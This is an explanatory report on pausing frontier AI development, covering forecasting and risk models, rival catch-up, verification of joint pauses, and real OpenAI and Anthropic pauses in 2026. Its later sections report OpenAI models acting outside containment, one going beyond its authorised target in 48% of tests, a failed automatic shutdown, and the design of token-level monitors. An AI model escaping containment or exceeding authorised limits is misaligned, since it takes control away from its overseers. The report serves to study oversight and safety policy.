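To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. If the equation is right, a given percentage increase in compute should raise time horizon by about the same percentage at any size. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% when they corrected for inefficient training. They do not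 consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and shows some sign of diminishing returns at the top. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. For week-long tasks, the delay would grow from two years to seven.

These forecasts concern a lasting slowdown, but the equations also apply to a short halt. If compute stops growing for six months and then resumes its old rate, every later milestone arrives six months late, because nothing in the model makes up for the missing growth. If experiments and training stop while new chips keep arriving, the delay fades. The developer resumes research with more compute, and the new work soon outweighs what it missed. The gap between its algorithms and the level they would have reached without the halt shrinks with a half-life of months at recent growth rates. In this model, whether a halt affects the supply of chips therefore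 matters more than how much research it interrupts.

A variant of the AI Futures Model simulates a harsher case, in which a developer loses 90% of its research compute. Takeoff is then about six times slower than if compute had stayed fixed, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder milestone, the median slowdown is about fivefold.

The slowdown is smaller than the tenfold cut because research loses less than training does. At first, capability grows at a tenth of its old rate. But the developer finds better methods faster than it can apply them, so each unit of training compute does more and progress partly recovers. Let N be the slowdown that remains:

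1. When the reduced developer reaches a given capability, it has a tenth of the training compute and is progressing N times more slowly. It therefore needs 10/N times as much software efficiency as an unrestricted developer had at that point.
2. Suppose that doubling software efficiency slows further software improvement by a factor of 2^r. The extra efficiency then slows the developer by (10/N)^r.
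3. If the cut in compute also reduces research effort by a factor of n, the total slowdown is N = n × (10/N)^r.

With n = 4 and r = 1, for example, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. N would equal n if improvements did not become harder to find (r = 0), and would approach the full factor of ten if they became very hard to find.

In the same equations, the developer makes up some of the delay once its compute returns. With a sixfold slowdown, it has 10/6, or about 1.7 times, as much software efficiency as it would normally have at that capability. When its compute rises tenfold, progress jumps to about 1.7 times the usual pace, then settles back as the extra efficiency is used up. If software efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, this makes up about 2.7 months of the delay. It would make up less during takeoff, when software improves faster. Most of the delay from a cut lasting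 a year or more would therefore remain.

### Whether software can improve itself without more compute

The models differ most over whether AI can keep making better AI on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume it cannot. In their main model, experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so neither human nor AI labour limits progress, and a ban on using the newest model for research would cause no delay. In the AI Futures Model, AI labour and judgement can speed up research even when compute does not grow, so a waiting period of weeks can move milestones by months. Gan takes a middle position, assuming that research speed rises by a fixed factor of ten over takeoff, in addition to steady growth in compute.

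The best recent evidence is METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This counts against treating compute as the only input to AI progress. It also surprised the AI Futures Project, whose fastest model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

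AI's acceleration of AI research does not prove that this feedback loop can sustain itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. But developers' compute was also growing, and the loop might weaken without that growth. Methods that help only in large training runs also count against a self-sustaining loop. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this makes little difference if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, guesses that they do, and asks them to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

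How quickly AI develops research judgement is just as uncertain. ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) adapts the AI Futures Model to separate judgement that AI can practise against quick, measurable results from judgement about whether those results have real value. If both improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If judgement about real value improves at one sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate delays the date by 20 months, at least four times as much as a 60- to 90-day waiting period does.

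Baseline dates are too uncertain for anyone to confirm a delay of a few weeks by checking when a milestone arrived, but the mechanisms are easier to test. Whitfill and colleagues' model would be wrong if compute growth halved for a year or two while time horizon kept doubling every seven months. The software loop in the AI Futures Model would look much weaker if each new model sped up research by less than the one before while a developer's compute stayed constant. Anthropic's 14-day rule also allows a small test of the projected delays from waiting periods. If researchers work no faster once they can use the new model, those projections are too high.

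Gan's catch-up result holds only if a developer stops capability research, keeps adding chips, and then returns to using the same share of its compute for research as before. If its compute has quadrupled by then, it should at first advance about twice as fast as it did just before the halt. If it only resumes its old pace, extra compute speeds up research less than Gan assumes, and more of the delay will last.

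## Models of safety research and rivals during a pause

If researchers use a pause well, AI can be safer than it would have been even after capability returns to its old path. In Gan's model, safety knowledge is a stock that grows with research. A larger stock lowers the danger of every later AI system, so a pause can keep reducing risk after developers have made up the lost time.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This hazard is the sum of state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having an AI system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates for as long as developers stay at that level. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. During a pause, step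 hazard stops but state hazard continues.

Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both hazards by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves them. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%.

### What a month of pause is worth

Suppose a developer pauses for a month and then advances through each level of capability at the pace it would have kept without the pause. The month adds an amount of knowledge m, which removes roughly a fraction m of the remaining hazard, A, but it also adds a hazard of w from one more month with the current model. The pause therefore lowers cumulative hazard by about mA − w.

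In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, so A starts at 1.386. With 5% of compute going to safety research, m is 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The first model is relatively safe, with w at 0.00235. A one-month pause at the start is then worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 72%.

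Gan's formulas give these values for later starts:

| Month of takeoff in which the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Benefit of a month (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (mA − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

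The value turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce.

A developer can learn faster during a pause by moving its capability compute to safety research. In the scenario, this raises safety compute elevenfold but the rate of learning only 2.16-fold, because of diminishing returns. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. By the same formula, a six-month pause cuts it to about 37%.

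Both figures assume that after the pause the developer follows its old path with a smaller share of its compute, so every milestone stays delayed. If it returns to spending half its compute on capability research, it makes up more than half of a lost year by the end of takeoff. Gan simulates a 12-month pause that starts in month 1.5 and is followed by this catch-up, and finds a 20% probability of catastrophe. Most of the pause's protection therefore remains even when the developer recovers much of the lost time.

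Suppose capability caught up completely, reaching each milestone on its original date. If safety research had continued at its usual rate, researchers would know no more at each milestone than they would have without the pause, because they would have had the same amount of time. Any lasting benefit would have to come from additional research. In the 12-month example, the extra compute adds about 1.2 to S, which would still cut the hazard at each later date by about 70%. The more completely capability catches up, the more the lasting benefit depends on researchers doing extra safety work during the pause.

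### How much rests on judgment

The main inputs are assumed rather than measured. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", and guessed that a regime of government-enforced risk limits could bring the probability down to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause during which compute does not grow, then solves for the productivity of safety research that would produce the 40%. The result, 8.3% a month, is therefore just an opinion about how much a year of delay would help, expressed as a monthly rate, and cannot be used as evidence that delay helps.

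However, an early pause could reduce risk even if safety research removed much less than 8.3% of later hazard a month. A month of pause leaves total risk unchanged when m equals w divided by A. With the scenario's hazards, that threshold is only about 0.2% a month at the start, but it rises to nearly 5% in month 15 and about 24% in month 17, so a late pause could easily do harm.

This result depends on how the hazard is spread across the capability range. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the second half of the range, which takes only the last three months. If early models were much more dangerous than that, pausing at their level would add more risk. The overall level of hazard matters less for timing. Gan notes that median probabilities in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, far below 75%. Scaling every hazard down in proportion would make each month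 of pause less valuable, but its value would still reach zero in month 15.9.

If safety research yields nothing, m is zero, and a month of pause only adds exposure to the current model. A 12-month pause at the start would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 75.7% if the developer resumed its old path afterwards.

Catch-up can reverse even this result. A developer that returns to its full research share with more compute spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points without any safety progress, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit would shrink or disappear if faster steps were disproportionately dangerous. A steady cap on research compute has no such rebound, and a cap that delays the end of takeoff by a year raises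 the probability by 5.4 points when safety research has no effect.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) raise the concern about exposure more generally. They argue that stagnation is not safe if a risky technology already exists, because development can bring technological solutions sooner and makes society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping everything, but it applies less directly to a pause on capability research alone, since safety research can continue. Gan's m then represents progress that would not occur in a general stagnation.

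### Pausing early or late

Gan's scenario favours an early pause partly because Gan assumes researchers learn equally fast at every stage and their knowledge never goes out of date. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

To see how much this matters, Gan simulates a 12-month pause with research compute moved to safety, and lets the start date vary:

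| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives the whole of takeoff | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 27% |

Tripled productivity alone does not justify delaying the pause, because most of the increase comes in the last few months, when holding capability at the level already reached is dangerous. Fading knowledge alone barely changes the best date. Together they move it to month 9.2, but an immediate pause would still cut the probability to 30%, only three points worse than pausing at month 9.2. Even this later pause begins less than a fifth of the way along the capability scale. In this scenario, a developer unsure when to pause therefore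 risks much less by pausing too early than too late.

Bostrom reaches a different answer by dividing the future into two phases. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers can study only its precursors, so they make moderate progress. Once developers have a system ready to deploy, researchers can test it directly and use it in their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

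In Bostrom's calculations, the best policy is often to pause at that point for months or a few years. In some cases, it is also better to speed up beforehand to reach the productive phase sooner.

The two models differ mainly in the risk they assign to waiting once the system is built. Bostrom places the risk of catastrophe at launch. Until then, the harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, which he sets at one death per 40 people a year, or about 0.002 per person per month. In Gan's scenario, having the final AI model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, nearly 300 times as much. Bostrom's late pause looks attractive if developers can keep a finished system contained while they study it, but Gan's figures are the better guide if they are already using it throughout the company or thieves could take it.

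Bostrom also has a different aim, to maximise the expected length and quality of life of people alive today. The harm from delay therefore includes deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. Someone concerned only with the risk of extinction would weigh those deaths differently, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later. In the introduction, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

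A further version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the system's risk by another 20%, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. Under the best policy, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A moratorium with a set expiry date allows this flexibility only if someone has the power to change the date.

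In Gan's model, the best length for a pause is either zero or as long as possible. If the first month lowers risk, so does the next, because the developer is still at the same level of capability and its knowledge continues to make waiting safer. Only an outside limit ends such a pause, and in Gan's scenario that limit is the arrival of a rival about a year later.

A year's delay may not be enough. To hold the hazard from each of three frontier companies to about 1.6% a month throughout takeoff, a regulator would need the hazard of operating the final model to fall 57-fold, or by nearly six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety research, so the work needs at least 17 months. An 18-month takeoff plus a year's delay provides 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

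### How long a rival needs to catch up

The estimate of a year is longer than the leader's lead of about six months because the follower has less and less to copy once the leader stops.

Suppose a follower is 6 points behind the leader and gains 1 point a month, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 through its own research. If it keeps gaining 1 point a month after the leader halts, it catches up in six months. But if its gains from copying shrink in proportion to the remaining gap, it is still 1.9 points behind after six months, and copying then adds only about 0.25 points a month. Catching up takes about 12 months.

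*Agreements Have a Clock* builds this into a full simulation, in which the follower's own research also speeds up over time. In the simulation, copying would have to supply 81% of the follower's progress at first to make the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time consistent. Nobody has measured this share directly. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, it would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

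The calibration also implies a very weak follower, whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same date and capability, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly ninefold US advantage in chips that Parrack cites. In Gan's equations, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would work at a third of the leader's speed. Simulated followers with 27% and 42% of the leader's research speed catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months, respectively. If China is the follower, it may therefore catch up in less than a year.

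### Whether a one-sided pause changes anything but the leader

The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that a rival will overtake the leader and train the same dangerous systems, perhaps with less care. Bostrom describes a leader that pauses alone as burning its lead, and points out that such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up.

The simulations partly support the objection. When both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety, the probability falls to 29%. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the first country to complete takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for instance by defending against its systems. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff with its usual level of safety research, the same pause lowers the probability only from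 99% to 94%.

The follower's approach to safety then matters more than who finishes first. If the follower learned as much from safety research as the leader does at full speed, the probability with a pause would be 62%. If it kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the probability would be 47%. A one-sided pause is therefore more useful if the leader shares what it learns, as the AI Futures Project's proposal for published safety research would require.

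The change of leader may be temporary. In the baseline simulation, the original leader still completes takeoff first even after a 36-month pause, less than four months after restarting. The follower overtakes the paused leader but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is too slow for it to finish. A stronger follower might well finish, so this result depends on the same doubtful calibration.

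The AI Futures Project mainly replies to the objection by arguing that slowing the United States also slows China. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The group adds that American companies could use the time to improve their security, which might leave them with a larger lead when they reach superhuman AI. In the simulations, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. This allows a longer pause, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 29% to 18%, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

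This reply works best for a follower that depends heavily on copying. A follower six months behind that kept pace entirely through its own research would reach the leader's current level in six months whether or not the leader stopped. The reply also concerns only speed, not whether the follower would be as careful with what it built.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping could avoid being overtaken. In the baseline, less than 1% of its compute is enough to keep it ahead, although its margin shrinks. A rule that allows 5% of compute for capability research and requires 25% for safety throughout takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 41%, and the leader keeps its lead. A 21-month lag on the models used for research raises the probability of catastrophe to 87%. The lag has most of its effect near the end of takeoff. That is an advantage when there is no rival, but here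 it gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous models of its own.

These simulations fix the follower's behaviour in advance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets companies choose between speed and safety in response to one another. In this model, policy changes risk by changing companies' incentives, so a pause that made rivals more cautious or more eager could have effects that do not appear in Gan's simulations.

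### A joint pause and the time left to respond

If both countries pause and continue safety research, neither gains on the other. In the simulations, a 12-month joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause to 7%, if the first arrival ends the danger from both.

Each country then has to worry that the other is cheating. The leader must detect a secret programme and restart its own development before the programme reaches the level at which the leader paused. The time a secret programme would need to reach that level shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's models improve.

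The 6-point example shows why. If compute doubles every six months, the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. Its own research would supply 0.2 points a month if it started cheating on the first day, but 0.8 if it started after two years. Copying would begin at 0.8 points a month either way, so the later start would close the 6-point gap in about five months instead of twelve.

The full simulation gives similar figures. *Agreements Have a Clock* also models inspections, assigning each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance the same.

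| Months since the joint pause began | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

The averages can exceed the catch-up times because deterrence requires only a 32% chance of detection. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

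Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the agreement is worth to them. With the example's payoffs and costs, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until at least month 31.8, and doubling it means the countries would never sign. These dates depend on invented payoffs, which by the paper's own account have no evidence behind them. The response time shrinks whatever the payoffs are, as long as compute keeps growing. A pause that also froze each country's compute would keep the response time at 12 months.

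In a joint six-month pause, the response time falls only from 12 months to about ten, so the problem is fairly small. It is more serious between closely matched rivals. On the first day of the agreement, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up within 4.4 months. That is too fast for the example's inspectors to deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. If inspections were half the price, they could deter cheating, but only early in the pause.

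## What happened when AI developers paused training

In simulations, developers stop and restart on known dates, but real developers have paused only a few times, and for weeks rather than months. No leading company adopted the best-known proposal for a pause.

### The open letter of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the labs refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque.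 The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter.

None of the leading developers announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that it was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini. Stability AI released a language model within a month of the letter, though it was far too weak to fall under the proposed pause. In July Musk introduced a new AI company, xAI, saying that he would still pause AI development if he could but that this did not seem realistic.

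Even so, anyone looking only at release dates could have wrongly concluded that the letter had paused progress at the frontier. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126.2, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 at the end of February 2024, more than eleven months after GPT-4's release. Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, which all came out during the proposed six months, score between 113 and 120. The most likely explanation is OpenAI's head start over its rivals, since it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public first saw it.

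Supporters came to judge the letter by its political effects. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that autumn that it had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to US Senate hearings and the AI safety summit Britain was about to host. Critics including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had objected within days that the letter dwelt on speculative future systems and neglected harms AI companies were already causing. Amodei later criticized the timing, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much.

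### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, each time after one of its models acted outside the environment meant to contain it. After the first incident, in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution with tighter security, then reviewed the affected work case by case.

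OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August, when it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It was still delaying its largest planned RL run until smaller runs had tested the safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. Many other Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI did not announce a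 halt to pretraining in the statement.

According to Liu's report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), Altman said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out about two weeks later (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 3 September 2026).

The second pause, announced in late September, was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that it covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI would resume only after it had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguards. It also decided to abandon training the model involved and start a new run with more alignment work.

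On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of frontier models on 1 October, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then it had added safeguards, including a ban on internet access during frontier training. TechSpot dates the incident that triggered the halt to 20 September, which would limit the halt to 11 days. The Reuters report dates the incident to 2 September, which would allow a halt of nearly a month. The Reuters report does not mention the largest planned run.

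OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, after meeting the conditions it had set for one. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, so meeting those conditions had not eliminated them all.

The next Astra model was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) lists two releases in between, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) also treats GPT-6 Astra as the direct predecessor. Customers therefore waited seven weeks after the delay for an improved Astra, although it may have been better than the one OpenAI held back.

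### Anthropic's delay

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers anyone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

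Anthropic calls its 14-day waiting period experimental and applies it only to a model that "advances the frontier". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that, according to the essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the delay, which Lifland projects would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

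| Step | What stopped | What carried on | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Smaller runs, safety work, preparation of GPT-6 Astra | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, from August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs to test safeguards | No date announced |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | 1 October |
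| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | RL training and other research | January at the earliest |

### What rivals did in the meantime

Rivals kept releasing models. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. By early September, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and several new Chinese models were also out by late November. Coordination also carried a legal risk. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

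A two-week pause could matter to the competition between the two leading American developers. In early August, OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index was 0.8 points below Anthropic's, or about three weeks of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was about five points behind Anthropic's best, or more than four months, so a two-week pause would have made little difference to China's position.

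### Release dates and scores before and after

Epoch AI refits the whole scale of its index as it adds models and benchmarks, so older scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, which charts the index. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 in September but 169 in Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. Each gain below is therefore the difference between a model's score and its predecessor's on the same version of the index, or the nearest available.

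| OpenAI model | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous model | Gain in points | Gain per year at that rate | Pause in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | 2.2 | 16 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 | 2.4 | 11 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | 4 | 26 | August |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 | About 5 | 24 | September |

OpenAI's scores rose faster during the intervals that contain a pause, and those intervals were not longer than the others, but this is poor evidence that developers rebound after a pause. OpenAI was already testing Astra by 7 August, and Altman had said that the pause would affect later models. AI research was also speeding up across the industry, so without a pause OpenAI might have improved faster than the old trend of 14 points a year.

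A comparison with Anthropic removes some of that problem, because both companies worked in the same conditions and Anthropic announced no comparable halt before November. OpenAI went from 0.8 points behind Anthropic before September to two points ahead after GPT-6 Astra's release, according to scores in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two companies were roughly level at about 174 by mid-November. OpenAI therefore gained nearly three points on Anthropic across its first pause and lost about two across its second. If the pauses caused these changes, they had opposite effects. The changes more likely reflect the timing of each company's model releases and measurement error.

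The index is too imprecise to measure the effect of pauses this short. If scores rise 14 points a year, a complete two-week stop lowers a score by about half a point, while Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either way. A complete stop would have to last 11 weeks to lower a score by three points, and OpenAI's stops were partial. The scores rule out a large setback, but they cannot show whether OpenAI lost two weeks, lost nothing or made up the lost time.

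### Doubts about whether the pauses were real

A pause barely slows a developer if it falls during a gap that would have occurred anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use the time and compute on later training stages. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but it is also consistent with an ordinary delay to the next run. Anthropic's original schedule would make the suspicion easy to test, but the company has not published it. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. That is some protection against a false claim, but not against a generous description of a delay that had little effect.

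Outsiders could not verify OpenAI's August pause either. The company announced it after some of the work had resumed. Liu reported that observers asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had completed its security work, and that some feared other labs would copy the explanation to excuse disappointing training runs. At the time, investors were complaining about OpenAI's slow revenue growth, and its quarterly operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Siegler mentioned other possible reasons for the pause, including a shortage of compute and a wish to limit spending or shut out competitors.

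OpenAI later abandoned a training run and held back a product that customers would have paid for, which makes it less likely that the pause was purely for publicity. But a company with a disappointing model might do the same, so we know that OpenAI gave something up but not why. Outside evaluators could help clarify a company's reasons. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could check when the company had planned to start a run and how it used its chips instead.

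The evidence is also limited because little time has passed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 47 days after it resumed training. Anthropic has not yet begun the run it postponed, so the first model that the postponement could delay is still months away. The most important thing OpenAI stopped was probably its largest planned run, and stopping it could also affect models that nobody outside the company has seen.

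### What outlasted the pauses

The clearest lasting change is in how OpenAI monitors its models. Before the summer, it concentrated monitoring on its riskiest training runs and internal uses. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in RL training or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

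TechSpot reported that in the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring sent an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Monitoring could also delay progress for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely. RL training involves running a model on large numbers of practice tasks, so this overhead may apply to much of the company's research. If the monitored work takes half of all research compute, the same research needs 10% more compute. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so the company falls behind by 365 × ln 1.1 / ln 12, or 14 days. If all research compute went to monitored work, the lag would be 27 days.

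A two-week halt to all progress would cause a similar delay, but a developer can recover from a halt. The lag from monitoring lasts as long as monitoring takes the same share of compute, even as OpenAI adds chips. The lag would shrink if OpenAI found detectors that use less compute, and monitoring might save time if it prevented another shutdown.

Evidence that the models themselves became safer is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But much of Astra's development came before the August pause, so the pause may explain little of the improvement. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later also shows that the improvement did not automatically carry over to the next version.

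The correction may have had a side effect in GPT-6.2 Astra. Keverenge reported that early testers complained the model sometimes stopped before finishing a task, as one might expect if OpenAI had made it less persistent. But nobody has established that connection, and OpenAI believes some reviewers missed its last-minute improvements.

Anthropic's waiting period will outlast its six-week delay if the company keeps to it. Moving researchers to safety work could have an even longer effect, since those who stay will keep producing results after pretraining resumes. Both changes are voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse either if competitors pulled ahead.

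## What happened when governments briefly cut off AI tools and chips

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause their own training, but governments have also imposed short halts. These applied to the use or sale of AI products rather than to research. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. The United States stopped sales of an Nvidia chip to China for about three months in 2025. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to take two models offline for 19 days.

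The Italian block comes closest to a natural experiment, an event that happens to affect one group but not a similar one, so researchers can compare the two. The two American cases lack a comparison group because Anthropic cut off all its users and the chip rule applied to every buyer in China.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. It added an age check for Italian users and a form that people across the European Union could use to object to training on their data, so the block changed the service outside Italy too.

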